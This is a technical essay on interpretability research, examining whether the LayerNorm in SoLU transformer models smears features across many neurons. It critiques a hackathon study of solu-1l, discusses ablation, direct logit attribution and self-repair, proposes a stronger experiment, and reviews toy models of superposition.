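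*NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) put a LayerNorm in the same place, between the activation function and the output matrix, in models with ordinary GELU activations. The aim was to even out the gradients, which determine how each weight changes in training. In a standard transformer, gradients are larger in early layers than in late ones, and the extra normalization steps bring them closer together. In a 125-million-parameter model, the full design, which included three other changes, reached a perplexity of 15.88 (*e* to the power of the loss, so lower is better). Without the LayerNorm on the neurons, perplexity rose to 16.14, and without any of the changes it was 16.37.

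GELU doesn't shrink spread features the way SoLU does, so this LayerNorm had no shrunken features to scale back up, yet it still helped slightly. The difference between 15.88 and 16.14 is about 0.016 nats of loss. In the SoLU paper, a 5% difference in model size corresponds to roughly 0.01 nats, and at that rate a model 30 to 50% smaller is worse by roughly 0.07 to 0.14 nats. The LayerNorm in the SoLU models therefore recovered perhaps four to eight times as much loss as the one in *NormFormer*. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different models and data, but it suggests that the ordinary training benefit of a LayerNorm is too small to explain the whole recovery.

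However, SoLU might have created a bigger training problem for LayerNorm to solve, because its outputs are so small. *A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem in a German-to-English translation model. Replacing the ReLU in the MLP layers with a softmax lowered the model's BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 34.22 to 33.08, and adding a LayerNorm brought it back to 34.21. The SoLU models showed the same fall and recovery, but Shen and colleagues explain it without mentioning superposition. They compared the variance of the MLP layer's output with the variance of the residual stream it was added to. The ratio was 0.27 with ReLU, 0.01 with softmax, and 0.34 with softmax and LayerNorm. With softmax alone, the residual stream swamped the layer's contribution.

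They used a plain softmax, without SoLU's multiplication by $x$, and put the LayerNorm after the output matrix. Because the output matrix is linear, a LayerNorm after it cancels the softmax denominator just as a LayerNorm before it does (again ignoring $\epsilon$). It could therefore restore spread features too, so smearing could have contributed to the recovery in the translation model. The experiment does establish that a softmax in the MLP layer creates a serious problem of scale, and that a LayerNorm removes it.

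SoLU alone hurt larger models more. Lost superposition might explain this, but the problem with activation scale can also grow with model size, because wider layers spread the softmax weight over more neurons.

Replacing the LayerNorm with a fixed multiplier on the SoLU output, the same for every token, could have helped to separate the two explanations. The output matrix could absorb the multiplier into its weights, so the layer couldn't compute anything new, and any gain would have to come from easier training. The multiplier also wouldn't selectively enlarge the output on tokens where SoLU had suppressed everything, which smearing requires. If it recovered most of the lost performance, the argument for smearing would be much weaker. If it recovered little, smearing would look more likely, although LayerNorm could still help training in ways that a fixed multiplier can't. Elhage and colleagues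 don't report such a comparison.

### The model with LayerNorm but no SoLU

In the interpretability ratings, neurons in the 16-layer control model scored about halfway between those in the ordinary model and those in the SoLU model.

The control led the ordinary model by around 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to +30. The LayerNorm could therefore account for anywhere from none to all of SoLU's 25-point gain. The raters would have needed about 240 neurons from each model, instead of 60, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 12 points.

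Still, the LayerNorm could plausibly improve interpretability on its own. It cancels the softmax denominator, so the competition between neurons that reaches the output of a SoLU model comes from LayerNorm's own division by the standard deviation. The control model has this competition too, but lacks the exponential, which exaggerates the differences between strong and weak neurons. If so, the LayerNorm both lets features spread across neurons pass through and somewhat favors putting features on single neurons, and calling it a loophole in SoLU describes only the first of these effects.

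The control can't show whether SoLU models smear features, because without SoLU nothing shrinks the spread features. Its loss could have helped assess the performance argument, since a large improvement over the ordinary model would have made easier training a much better explanation for the recovery. But Elhage and colleagues report only the control's interpretability score. They also don't describe comparing the control's neurons before and after the LayerNorm, which would have shown how many unrelated examples a LayerNorm brings in when no SoLU has suppressed anything beforehand.

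### The missing measurement of the output

The before-and-after comparison looked at small activations but not at their effect on the model's predictions. The performance argument concerns predictions, but it treats the LayerNorm as a whole and doesn't show which activations were responsible for the gain. The smearing hypothesis needs evidence linking small activations to predictions. The SoLU paper doesn't provide that evidence, and it didn't test whether removing small activations increases the loss.

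One could mean-ablate the left/right neuron after the LayerNorm, on the unrelated tokens where it is weakly active, and see whether the next-token loss rises. A change in the logits alone wouldn't be enough, because noise can change them too. Bagiński and colleagues made a similar measurement in solu-1l the following year, removing weak activations and recording the effect on the loss.

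## The direct test in a one-layer model

In 2023, Mateusz Bagiński, Alana Xiang, Kunvar Thaman, Rohan Gupta and a participant who went by j1ng3r looked for a link between small activations and predictions. They did this at the tenth Alignment Jam, an interpretability hackathon run by the AI safety organisation Apart Research.

In their seven-page report, the team warn that they wrote it quickly, that the code may have bugs, and that nobody carefully checked the results. The title page lists Nanda and two others on a separate line without explaining their role, so his name there doesn't show that he vouched for the findings.

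### Why one layer helps

The team's model, Nanda's solu-1l, has one set of attention heads followed by one MLP layer.

An earlier hackathon project, jakub151's *The Start of Investigating a 1-Layer SoLU Model*, studied how the same kind of model gets from a verb to a fitting noun, such as from "swim" to "pool". One attention head seemed to be important. When Nanda judged the project, he asked whether the head raised the noun's logit directly or passed information to MLP neurons that raised it.

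An attention head in a one-layer model can affect the logits directly or indirectly, but an MLP neuron can affect them only directly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a public tracker for the problems on Nanda's list, gives this as the reason neurons in one-layer models are particularly easy to reverse-engineer.

In a one-layer model, a neuron that is nearly inactive before the post-activation LayerNorm but matters to the prediction must have a noticeable direct effect on at least one logit.

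### Nanda's three suggestions

Nanda had proposed three ways to look for smearing in solu-1l:

1. Check how much the LayerNorm scale factor varies between tokens and inputs.
2. Look for tokens on which a neuron has a comparatively low activation before the LayerNorm but a high DLA.
3. Look for tokens on which the MLP layer has a high DLA but no single neuron does.

The team tried all three suggestions. They measured the scale factor on texts of different lengths, and for the second suggestion they used ablation instead of the suggested DLA. For the third, they used both a score based on ablation and a plot of the layer's DLA.

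### The scale factor on texts of different lengths

Bagiński and colleagues fed the model three kinds of prompt and increased the length of each. They computed one divided by the standard deviation of the vector entering the MLP block's LayerNorm, presumably the extra LayerNorm after SoLU.

On sentences written by ChatGPT, the scale factor grew "vaguely logarithmically" with the number of tokens. Under logarithmic growth, each doubling of the length adds about the same amount, so the factor rises as much from 10 to 20 tokens as from 20 to 40. Growth also looked logarithmic on the second kind of prompt, a start-of-text marker followed by the word "ice" repeated.

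The team also generated a string of random words and fed the model longer and longer prefixes of it. The factor peaked at about 15 tokens and declined steadily beyond 25. The team was surprised, having expected the factor to grow as it had on the other prompts.

The smearing hypothesis predicts a difference between tokens with a strongly active neuron and tokens without one, but the team didn't sort tokens that way. It doesn't predict how the scale factor depends on the length of a text. The team also discusses only the shapes of the curves, not the size of the changes, although Nanda's suggestion was about the amount of variation.

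The "ice" prompts are the easiest to reason about because every position after the opening marker holds the same word. In a one-layer model, the only things that can change along the prompt are the position and how the attention heads divide their attention between the marker and the copies of "ice". The MLP layer therefore receives almost no new content as the prompt gets longer. If the scale factor rises anyway, length alone can raise it, and the similar rise on ordinary sentences may be unrelated to the features in those sentences.

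The curves might also depend on how the team summarized each prompt. They don't specify whether a point shows the scale factor at the last token or an average over the whole text, and an unusual first token could skew an average. Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, confirmed that GPT-2 models give the first token a disproportionately long vector in the residual stream. If the first token's activations in solu-1l were also unusually large, its scale factor would be low. It would pull the average down much more in a short prompt than in a long one, so the curve would climb and then flatten even if all the later tokens had the same factor. This may not happen in solu-1l, because the growth in GPT-2 appears in layers after the first and solu-1l has only one layer.

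### Removing weak activations

The second experiment comes closest to testing whether small activations affect predictions. The team took some of the ChatGPT sentences and, at each position, selected the 10% of neurons with the smallest values before the LayerNorm. They then reran solu-1l with those neurons' values ablated after the LayerNorm and recorded how much the loss changed.

Selecting neurons before the LayerNorm and ablating them after it suits the hypothesis well, because the selected neurons look inactive and the ablation removes the values that the output matrix uses. Ablating after the LayerNorm also leaves the other neurons' activations unchanged, whereas ablating before it would change them.

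The team plotted each activation in the lowest 10% against its effect on the loss and looked for a distinct cluster of points with a large effect. They found none, either then or when they repeated the experiment with all the activations.

The repetition was necessary because "low" can mean low compared with activations on other tokens or low compared with other neurons at the same position. In the earlier example, the 16 neurons that share a feature have tiny values before the LayerNorm compared with a single strong neuron on another token. But the remaining neurons are at zero, so the 16 have the highest values at their own position. The lowest 10% would leave them out, while the plot of all activations would include them.

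Such a feature could have been easy to see in that second plot. In the example, each of the 16 neurons adds 3.2 to some token's logit. If that token is correct and the model gives it a 50% probability, removing one of the neurons raises the loss by about 2.5 nats. For a feature spread over all 2,048 neurons, the same calculation gives about 0.014 nats, which would be hard to notice among thousands of other points. The empty plots are therefore evidence mainly against features that are carried by a few neurons and strongly affect the predictions on these sentences.

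### Is ablation the same as DLA here?

Nanda had suggested DLA for this check. Bagiński and colleagues argue that ablation should give the same result, because the MLP layer in a one-layer model affects the logits only directly.

This is nearly right for the logits, apart from the effect of the final LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues removed every LayerNorm from GPT-2 models and reported that direct logit attribution (DLA) matches a component's measured direct effect exactly only in models without LayerNorm.

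The larger difference is that the team measured the loss, which depends on all the logits together and on which token actually came next. Let $d_t$ be the neuron's DLA for token $t$, $p_t$ the probability that the model gave to that token before the ablation, and $c$ the correct token. If ablation sets the neuron to zero and the final scale factor stays fixed, the loss changes by

$$\Delta\text{loss} = d_c + \ln \sum_t p_t\,e^{-d_t}$$

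Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the logit of "pool" and nothing to any other logit. If "pool" is the correct next token and has a probability of 50%, removing the neuron raises the loss by about 2.4 nats. If "pool" is wrong and has a probability of 1%, removing the neuron lowers the loss by about 0.01 nats. The neuron's DLA for "pool" is 3 in both cases. A neuron that adds 3 to every logit has no effect on the loss, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

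Measuring the loss has some merit because, under the smearing hypothesis, the enlarged activations help the model predict text, and a large DLA for a token that was never a serious candidate wouldn't support that claim. But the loss can miss a real smeared feature if the feature happens to favour the wrong token in the sentences the team used. A search with DLA would have found the feature and left the researchers to work out whether it was useful. Running both tests would have been better, and would have taken little extra work in a model of this size.

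### Important positions without an outstanding neuron

For Nanda's third suggestion, the team gave every position in a prompt a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{ablation loss} \times \frac{1}{\text{maximum activation} - \text{mean activation}}$$

The ablation loss is the increase in loss from ablating that position. The other factor, the inverse outlier score, uses the activations before the LayerNorm and is high when the most active neuron is barely above the average. A position should therefore score highly if the MLP layer matters there and no single neuron dominates, as we would expect where a feature is widely smeared.

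In the earlier worked examples, the inverse outlier score rises as intended when more neurons share the input. For an input of length 10, it is about 0.11 when a single neuron carries the input, about 74 when 16 neurons share it, and about 9,300 when all 2,048 do. These values are calculated from the formulas, not taken from the hackathon. This factor can vary far more than the ablation loss does, so a position where all 2,048 neurons share the input would need only a tiny effect on the loss to outscore one where a single neuron decides the prediction.

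The team then tested whether the LayerNorm enlarged activations at the high-scoring positions more than at random ones. They divided each group's mean activation after the LayerNorm by its mean activation before it, and found no difference between the groups.

This result is doubtful. When no neuron is far above the average, SoLU activations have a small standard deviation, so the LayerNorm should enlarge them more whether or not the model smears anything. The ratio is probably the problem, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, and any mean left in its output comes from the learned gain and bias.

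### The attribution plot

In the last experiment, Bagiński and colleagues returned to DLA, looking for "special tokens" on which the MLP layer has a high DLA but none of its neurons does. They plotted how the layer's DLA is distributed on different tokens.

They draw no conclusion from it, and don't say whether any token met the condition. The plot also shows only the layer's total, which covers one of the condition's two requirements. A high total could come from one strong neuron or from small contributions across the whole layer. To tell these apart, one has to measure each neuron's contribution and, for instance, count how many of the largest ones it takes to reach half the total.

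The experiment isn't evidence for or against smearing. Unfortunately, it stopped at plots of single activations, which would miss a feature spread over the whole layer.

### The team's verdict

Bagiński and colleagues "failed to find compelling evidence" of smearing, but they don't claim to have refuted it. They say it remains unresolved whether smearing explains the "suspicious performance gain" that solu-1l gets from its LayerNorm.

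That last phrase relies on a performance gain that the hackathon team didn't measure, since they didn't compare solu-1l with a version that lacked the extra LayerNorm. Anthropic found the gain in preliminary experiments on its own models. SoLU alone hurt Anthropic's larger models more, so a one-layer model may have had less performance to recover, and therefore less need for smearing, than the models that first raised the suspicion.

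The team published a link to their code and prompts on GitHub and adapted parts of the code from one of Nanda's example notebooks. Nobody seems to have published a replication, and no judges' comments on the project appear to be public. The tracker *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists no existing work on the smearing problem and nobody working on it, although people were still adding entries for other problems in April 2024. This is only weak evidence that no other work exists, because the tracker doesn't list the hackathon report either. Two members of the team had signed up for other problems on the tracker, Thaman for several nearby ones about superposition in the spring of 2023 and Xiang for one about how models choose pronouns.

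The team propose repeating the experiments on a broader set of prompts. They also leave open why the scale factor falls on long strings of random words but keeps growing when a single word repeats, and whether they missed evidence of smuggled features in their ablation experiments.

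## Why the direct test found nothing, and what a stronger test needs

The null result could mean that solu-1l smears few or no features, or that it smears some and the hackathon experiments couldn't have detected them. It is evidence against smearing only if the experiments would probably have detected smearing had it been there.

Suppose we initially put the probability of smearing at 50%. If the experiments had an 80% chance of detecting smearing if it exists, the null result should lower our estimate to about 17%. If they had only a 20% chance, the estimate should fall to about 44%. (Both figures assume that the experiments never raise a false alarm.) Nobody has measured the chance of detection for solu-1l, but a rough calculation suggests it was close to zero for features spread over most of the layer.

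### Measurements that come out the same either way

The scale factor depends on the whole activation vector, so it changes whenever the activations do. The earlier example layer, with one left/right neuron and random inputs everywhere else, has no smeared features, yet its factor is about 125 on a left/right token and about 316 on other tokens, with $\epsilon$ at 0.00001. The factor would vary in almost any SoLU model, so only a nearly constant factor would have been informative, and the test did not find one.

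Bagiński and colleagues named the learned gain as the possible amplifier, but they plotted one divided by the standard deviation, so naming the gain affects their explanation more than their measurement.

The comparison of mean activations before and after the LayerNorm has a worse problem, because LayerNorm removes the mean. A ratio of standard deviations would have measured the enlargement. But even in a model with no smearing, that ratio would probably have been higher at positions without an outstanding neuron than at random positions.

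### Removing one neuron at a time

The ablation experiment measured effects on predictions but plotted them separately for each activation. If 2,048 neurons share a 2-nat effect equally, each accounts for about 0.001 nats.

Even that figure is usually too high, because the loss doesn't rise in a straight line. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, and an ablation lowers that token's logit by $d$ and leaves the other logits alone. The earlier formula for the change in loss then simplifies to

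$$\Delta\text{loss} = \ln\left(p + (1-p)\,e^{d}\right)$$

While $d$ is small, the loss rises by only about $(1-p)\,d$. When the model is confident, $1-p$ is small, so the first small reductions in the logit barely raise the loss. The table shows a token with a probability of 90%, where removing the whole feature raises the loss by 2 nats and each neuron contributes equally to the logit.

| Neurons removed together | Rise in loss, in nats |
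|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 |
| 205 | 0.05 |
| 1,024 | 0.53 |
| 2,048 | 2.0 |

If we removed each neuron separately and added up all 2,048 effects, we would get about 0.42 nats, roughly a fifth of the feature's effect.

A computer can easily measure a change of 0.0002 nats, but other neurons also change the loss. If the typical neuron at that position changes it by 0.01 nats in either direction, the 2,048 points that belong to the smeared feature lie in the middle of the cloud and don't form the distinct cluster the team was looking for.

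*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between single and joint removal, though in attention heads instead of neurons. It studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads are mainly responsible for producing "Mary". Removing them lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

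Neurons in solu-1l can't back each other up in this way, because they all work in parallel in the model's only MLP layer, and removing one after the LayerNorm doesn't change the others' activations. But the curvature of the loss is enough to make their separate effects add up to less than the effect of removing them together.

### Which activations are the smallest?

For the first of their two plots, Bagiński and colleagues took the 10% of activations "with the smallest values" at each position. That could mean the values closest to zero or the most negative ones. A program that sorts the numbers without taking absolute values will select the most negative.

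In a SoLU layer, a neuron with input $x$ has the value $xe^x$ before the division by the softmax denominator. This value is lowest at $x = -1$, where it is about −0.37, and returns to almost zero for strongly negative inputs (about −0.0005 at $x = -10$). The most negative activations therefore belong to neurons with inputs near −1, not to the neurons with the most negative inputs.

At a position in the random layer where the left/right neuron is also quiet, and with $\epsilon$ set to zero for simplicity, the typical activation has a size of about 1 after the LayerNorm. The most negative tenth lie between about −1.1 and −1.8, which puts them in the top quarter of the layer by absolute size. The tenth closest to zero before the LayerNorm end up between −0.3 and −0.07, and removing those would hardly change anything.

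Neither selection finds neurons that the LayerNorm has raised above their neighbours, because LayerNorm can't change the order of the neurons at any one position, apart from the effect of its learned gain and bias. It subtracts the same mean from every neuron and multiplies by the same factor. The selection should have compared each neuron's activation with its activations on other tokens. The second plot avoided this problem because it covered all the activations.

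### Missing controls

The experiments had no positive control, meaning a case where researchers had planted a smeared feature themselves. If the plots had revealed a planted feature spread over 16 neurons but not one spread over 200, readers would know which smeared features the empty plots rule out.

The team didn't run the same analysis on a GELU model either. Even if they had found that weak activations matter in solu-1l, they couldn't have told whether SoLU and its LayerNorm were responsible, because weak activations may matter just as much in an ordinary model, where no softmax shrinks them.

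ChatGPT wrote the ablation prompts, whereas the name of solu-1l's repository suggests that the model learned from web text and code. Superposition works best for rare features, and a small set of tidy English sentences is unlikely to contain any particular one. A feature that occurs on one token in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing in 500 tokens. The hypothesis allows for many such features, so some would probably appear, but each would contribute only a few points to the plot.

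Finally, the team didn't decide beforehand how large an effect would count as a positive result. They judged by eye whether a distinct cluster had formed, so it's hard to say what they would have accepted.

Larger studies usually choose what to test using one set of data and run the test on another. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 exploratory prompts to choose which attention heads to damage and how badly, then measured the effects on 2,000 other prompts. It would be unreasonable to expect a hackathon project to do the same.

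### How the final LayerNorm distorts ablation and DLA

Even with good controls, solu-1l's final LayerNorm would remain a difficulty, because an ablation changes its scale factor and DLA doesn't.

The disagreement can be large. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues compared DLA with the true direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small. They measured the direct effect by subtracting a head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the LayerNorm scale factor. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

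Ablation and DLA differed by half in the GPT-2 comparison, even though it left out every effect that passes through later layers. This weakens the hackathon team's argument that the two measures must agree in a one-layer model. Nobody has measured the difference for solu-1l's neurons, so it may be larger or smaller. But we can't assume it is negligible just because a single neuron's contribution is small. Halving a small contribution to the residual stream halves its DLA and roughly halves the change in the scale factor, so the percentage difference stays about the same.

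Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, had already worked out how LayerNorm can hide the effect of an ablation. Self-repair is their term for the way a model's output changes less after an ablation than the removed component's direct effect would suggest. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the numbers that the final LayerNorm divides by before and after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the component's direct effect. If nothing else reacts, the correct token's logit changes by

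$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Removing a useful component usually shortens the residual stream vector, because the components tend to point in similar directions. $S'$ is then smaller than $S$, so the LayerNorm scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, and we remove a head that contributes 0.5. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution.

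For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio on the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The ratio was above one on all of these tokens after zero ablation, on 99% after mean ablation, and on 91% when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. Zero ablation disturbed the scale most, and sometimes raised the correct logit even though the removed head had been supporting it. Across models, they estimated that LayerNorm compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat this number as an indication that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

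Later studies of deeper models found smaller contributions from renormalization. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disturbed one or two central neurons in models of seven to nine billion parameters and measured how other components' influence on a true-or-false answer changed. Renormalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues attributed at most 0.21 logits of repair in GPT-2 XL to the final LayerNorm. When they removed more than about 140 heads, the LayerNorm made the damage slightly worse.

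These lower figures may not hold for solu-1l. In a deep model, later heads and neurons can do most of the compensating. In solu-1l, only the final LayerNorm comes after the neurons, so any compensation for removing them has to come from there. Rushing and Nanda examined a similar case, a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where LayerNorm was also the only component that could compensate.

They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the LayerNorm, which means keeping the scale factor from the original run. But freezing hides any effect a neuron has through the scale factor. GPT-2 has *confidence neurons*, which write large vectors to the residual stream but affect all the logits almost equally. The softmax ignores an equal shift, so these neurons seem useless when measured by DLA. But they lengthen the residual stream, which changes the final scale factor and makes all the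 model's predictions more or less confident. When Baroni and colleagues ablated three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium, the loss rose, but the same ablations had no effect in their version of the model without LayerNorm.

A smeared feature might work like this too. A search based on DLA would miss it, and so would an ablation with the final scale factor frozen. Researchers therefore need to run the ablation both with the factor frozen and with it free to change.

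### Why removing GPT-2's LayerNorms doesn't test SoLU's

Baroni and colleagues removed every LayerNorm from four GPT-2 models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, with little loss in performance. This may seem to be a much larger test that the smearing hypothesis failed, since models that can work without LayerNorm presumably don't rely on it to recover hidden features.

The researchers replaced one LayerNorm's standard deviation with a fixed average, trained the model briefly until it had adjusted, and then moved on to the next. Removing all the LayerNorms at once damaged the models beyond repair. On a filtered collection of varied text, the finished models' loss was 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than the best comparison model's. The researchers concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The later conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm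 at Inference Time*, claims only that LayerNorm isn't essential for comparable performance in these models.

But GPT-2's LayerNorms all act on the residual stream, not between an activation function and the output matrix, where Elhage and colleagues put their extra LayerNorm. GPT-2 also uses GELU, which doesn't shrink spread features, so removing all of GPT-2's LayerNorms has no bearing on the smearing hypothesis.

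Applying the same procedure to the extra LayerNorm in solu-1l would be more relevant. It might also be harder, because a fixed average is a good substitute only if the standard deviation doesn't vary much, and the earlier worked example suggests it could vary a lot.

The outcome would be hard to interpret as well. If the final loss were small, the original model might still have smeared features that the additional training moved elsewhere. A large loss might only mean that the model had come to depend on a steady activation size. Intervening on the unchanged model avoids both problems.

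### A stronger test, step by step

The following design combines the missing controls with methods from the self-repair studies. Its numbers are suggestions, and nobody seems to have run the experiment.

1. **Set the standards first.** Take ordinary text of the kind the model was trained on and divide it in two. Use one part to make every choice below and the other for the final measurement. Decide on the smallest effect worth finding, perhaps 0.01 nats per token on average, which in Anthropic's models was worth about 5% of model size. If the effect varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, about 7,000 independent tokens give an 80% chance of detecting it. Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so 100,000 tokens from many documents would be safer.

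2. **Plant a spread feature.** In a copy of the model, find the positions where the next token really is "the". At those positions, add a faint pattern of positive and negative values to the inputs of some chosen neurons. Then adjust the output matrix so that this pattern raises the logit of "the". The copy now has a smeared feature that improves its predictions by a known amount. Make several copies, with the pattern spread over 16, 64, 512 and 2,048 neurons, and tune each one so that the feature is worth 0.01 nats per token. Whoever runs the remaining steps shouldn't know which copies contain a feature.

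3. **Select the quiet activations.** Use absolute values before the extra LayerNorm, and compare each neuron with itself on other tokens. For example, an activation could count as quiet if it is below 1% of the neuron's usual level when it fires strongly. On some tokens this will select almost the whole layer, and those are the tokens where the hypothesis expects smeared features to matter.

4. **Remove them together.** After the extra LayerNorm, replace all the quiet activations on a token at once with each neuron's average over the tokens on which it is quiet. Zero isn't a neutral replacement here, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so a neuron that was at zero before it normally comes out at some other value. Repeat the ablation with the activations moved a quarter, half and three quarters of the way to the average.

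5. **Freeze the final scale factor.** Measure the loss with the final LayerNorm's scale factor held at its original value, then again with it free to change, and report the difference separately.

6. **Compare with a random change of equal length.** Any large change to the activations can raise the loss, so the rise needs a baseline. Take the change that step 4 would make on an unrelated token, scale it to the same length, and apply that instead.

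7. **Limit the enlargement.** Leave the activations as they are, but cap the extra LayerNorm's scale factor at its typical value on tokens where some neuron is strongly active. Finally, repeat steps 3 to 6 on a one-layer GELU model trained on the same data.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that every ablation removes some amount of a signal, and that zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping in other text remove different, uncontrolled amounts that vary from prompt to prompt. Step 4 therefore uses partial removals of several measured sizes, which give a curve that is more informative than a single point. If the quiet activations carry useful features, the loss should rise slowly at first and then faster, as in the table above. If they are noise, the loss should stay flat or even fall a little.

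Step 6 uses the change from an unrelated token as its baseline because that change has a realistic shape but shouldn't remove anything necessary for the token being tested. Random groups of neurons whose activations have the same combined length would be a worse baseline. On a token where the whole layer is quiet, any random group consists of quiet neurons, so it would be much the same as the group under test.

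Matching the lengths of the changes after the output matrix is also better than matching them before it. The matrix ignores most of the layer's dimensions, so two changes of equal length before it could differ greatly in how much of each lies in those dimensions.

Gong and colleagues show why such matching is worthwhile. They tested whether their method found the backup heads because of which heads they removed, or only because the removal disrupted the model. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 closest to the real set in depth, damage and change in the output. Removing those sets exposed the backups no better than chance. A test of smearing, though, must not match the sets on damage, because damage is what it is meant to measure.

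The same study supports freezing the scale factor. With the LayerNorms frozen, the method separated backup heads from other heads more accurately, and its score rose from 0.941 to 0.983 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The changing scale factors had mostly added apparent effects to heads that weren't backups.

### What would count for each side

The planted features come first because, if the analysis misses them, finding no natural smearing is uninformative. If it detects features spread over 16 or 64 neurons but not over 2,048, a null result applies only to smearing over the smaller numbers of neurons.

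Smearing would gain strong support if removing the quiet activations together raised the loss by over 0.01 nats per token more than the random change did. The increase should come mainly from tokens without a strongly active neuron, and capping the scale factor should raise the loss by a similar amount on the same tokens. The capping result would tie the effect to LayerNorm's enlargement, which distinguishes smearing from ordinary superposition. The effect should also be clearly smaller in the GELU model.

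Another explanation could still account for much of this. A quiet activation may be a weak version of the neuron's own main feature, such as a faint response of the left/right neuron to the word "sideways". Removing thousands of these at once could raise the loss even if no feature is spread across neurons. To rule this out, researchers would have to find at least some specific features in the quiet activations and show that each needs many neurons. If a feature is weak but aligned with one neuron, restoring that neuron should recover most of the lost performance, whereas restoring any single neuron should recover almost none of it if the feature is smeared.

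The results would count against the hypothesis if the analysis reliably found the planted features at every width, but removing the natural small activations raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats and no more than the random change did. Capping the scale factor should then barely raise the loss either. Small activations might still carry a few features in solu-1l, but their effect would be too small to explain why the extra LayerNorm restores performance.

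Even a clear negative result in solu-1l would not rule out smearing in larger SoLU models, which lost more performance without the LayerNorm. The test is harder to run in those models because later layers can compensate for what an ablation removes, and the amount of compensation changes with model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing attention heads that together contributed 0.5 logits to the right answer. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, still had a net loss of about 0.38 logits.

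If SoLU models behave similarly, the same smeared feature could look unimportant in a small model and important in a large one only because the small model repairs itself better. Researchers could prevent this by holding the later layers' outputs at their original values, but they would then measure only the feature's direct effect on the logits and miss its effects through those layers.

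## Toy networks in which the features are known

Smeared features are hard to find in solu-1l partly because nobody has a list of the features it uses. In a toy network, the experimenter invents the features, makes each input a vector of them, and sets a training target that specifies what the network should do with each one. Researchers can then read from the weights how many neurons carry a feature, instead of guessing from text examples.

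### When features share dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built the best-known networks of this kind for their toy-model paper in 2022. Each input has $n$ features. A feature is usually zero, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ squeezes the input into $m$ dimensions, fewer than $n$, and the same matrix transposed, with a bias and a ReLU, tries to restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

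The loss is the squared error, weighted by the importance that the experimenters assign to each feature. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. If this column is perpendicular to all the others, the feature has a dimension to itself.

One of the networks had five dimensions and 20 features of decreasing importance. When every feature was always present, the network gave the five most important features a dimension each and dropped the other 15. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them along overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones.

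The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows why rarity matters. The network can drop one feature or store both with opposite signs, $W = (1, -1)$. If it stores both, the outputs are $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, which are correct unless both features are present. If the features are equally important and each is present with probability $p$, the expected squared error is $p^2/3$ for storing both and $p/3 - p^2/4$ for dropping one and always guessing its average. Storing both is better when $p$ is below about 0.57, and at $p = 0.01$ its error is roughly a hundred times smaller. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions is never worthwhile.

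Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks also switch abruptly between dropping a feature, having it share a dimension with others, and giving it a dimension of its own. Features that tend to appear together get perpendicular directions where there is room, while features that rarely appear together readily share a dimension.

The hidden layer in these networks has no activation function, so it has no neurons in the sense used here. When the researchers added a ReLU to it, features began to line up with neurons. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron carried one feature when features were common and several when they were rare. But the task was only to copy the input, and the hidden ReLU doesn't help with that. When given a bias, the network shifted its neurons into the range where ReLU leaves its input unchanged.

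### Storing features and computing them

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, distinguish two kinds of superposition. Representational superposition compresses features so that a later layer can recover them, as in the residual stream. Computational superposition occurs when a layer extracts or computes more features than it has neurons, as in MLP neurons. The smearing hypothesis concerns MLP neurons, so results about representational superposition are only indirect evidence about it.

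The two also have very different limits. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, explain that if only a few features are active at once, a layer of width $m$ can store a number of them that grows exponentially with $m$. For certain families of tasks that combine pairs of features with a logical AND, a network of fixed depth and numerical precision can compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ outputs. (That limit applies to a design that must be able to perform any task in the family. A single task may need less.)

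To study computation, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each input, with inputs now ranging from −1 to 1. Since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, each feature needs two neurons if features don't share them, so the network's 40 neurons would be enough for only 20 of its 100 features. Each neuron handled one feature when features were common, but when features were rare enough, they shared neurons, and the network computed useful approximations for more features than it had neurons.

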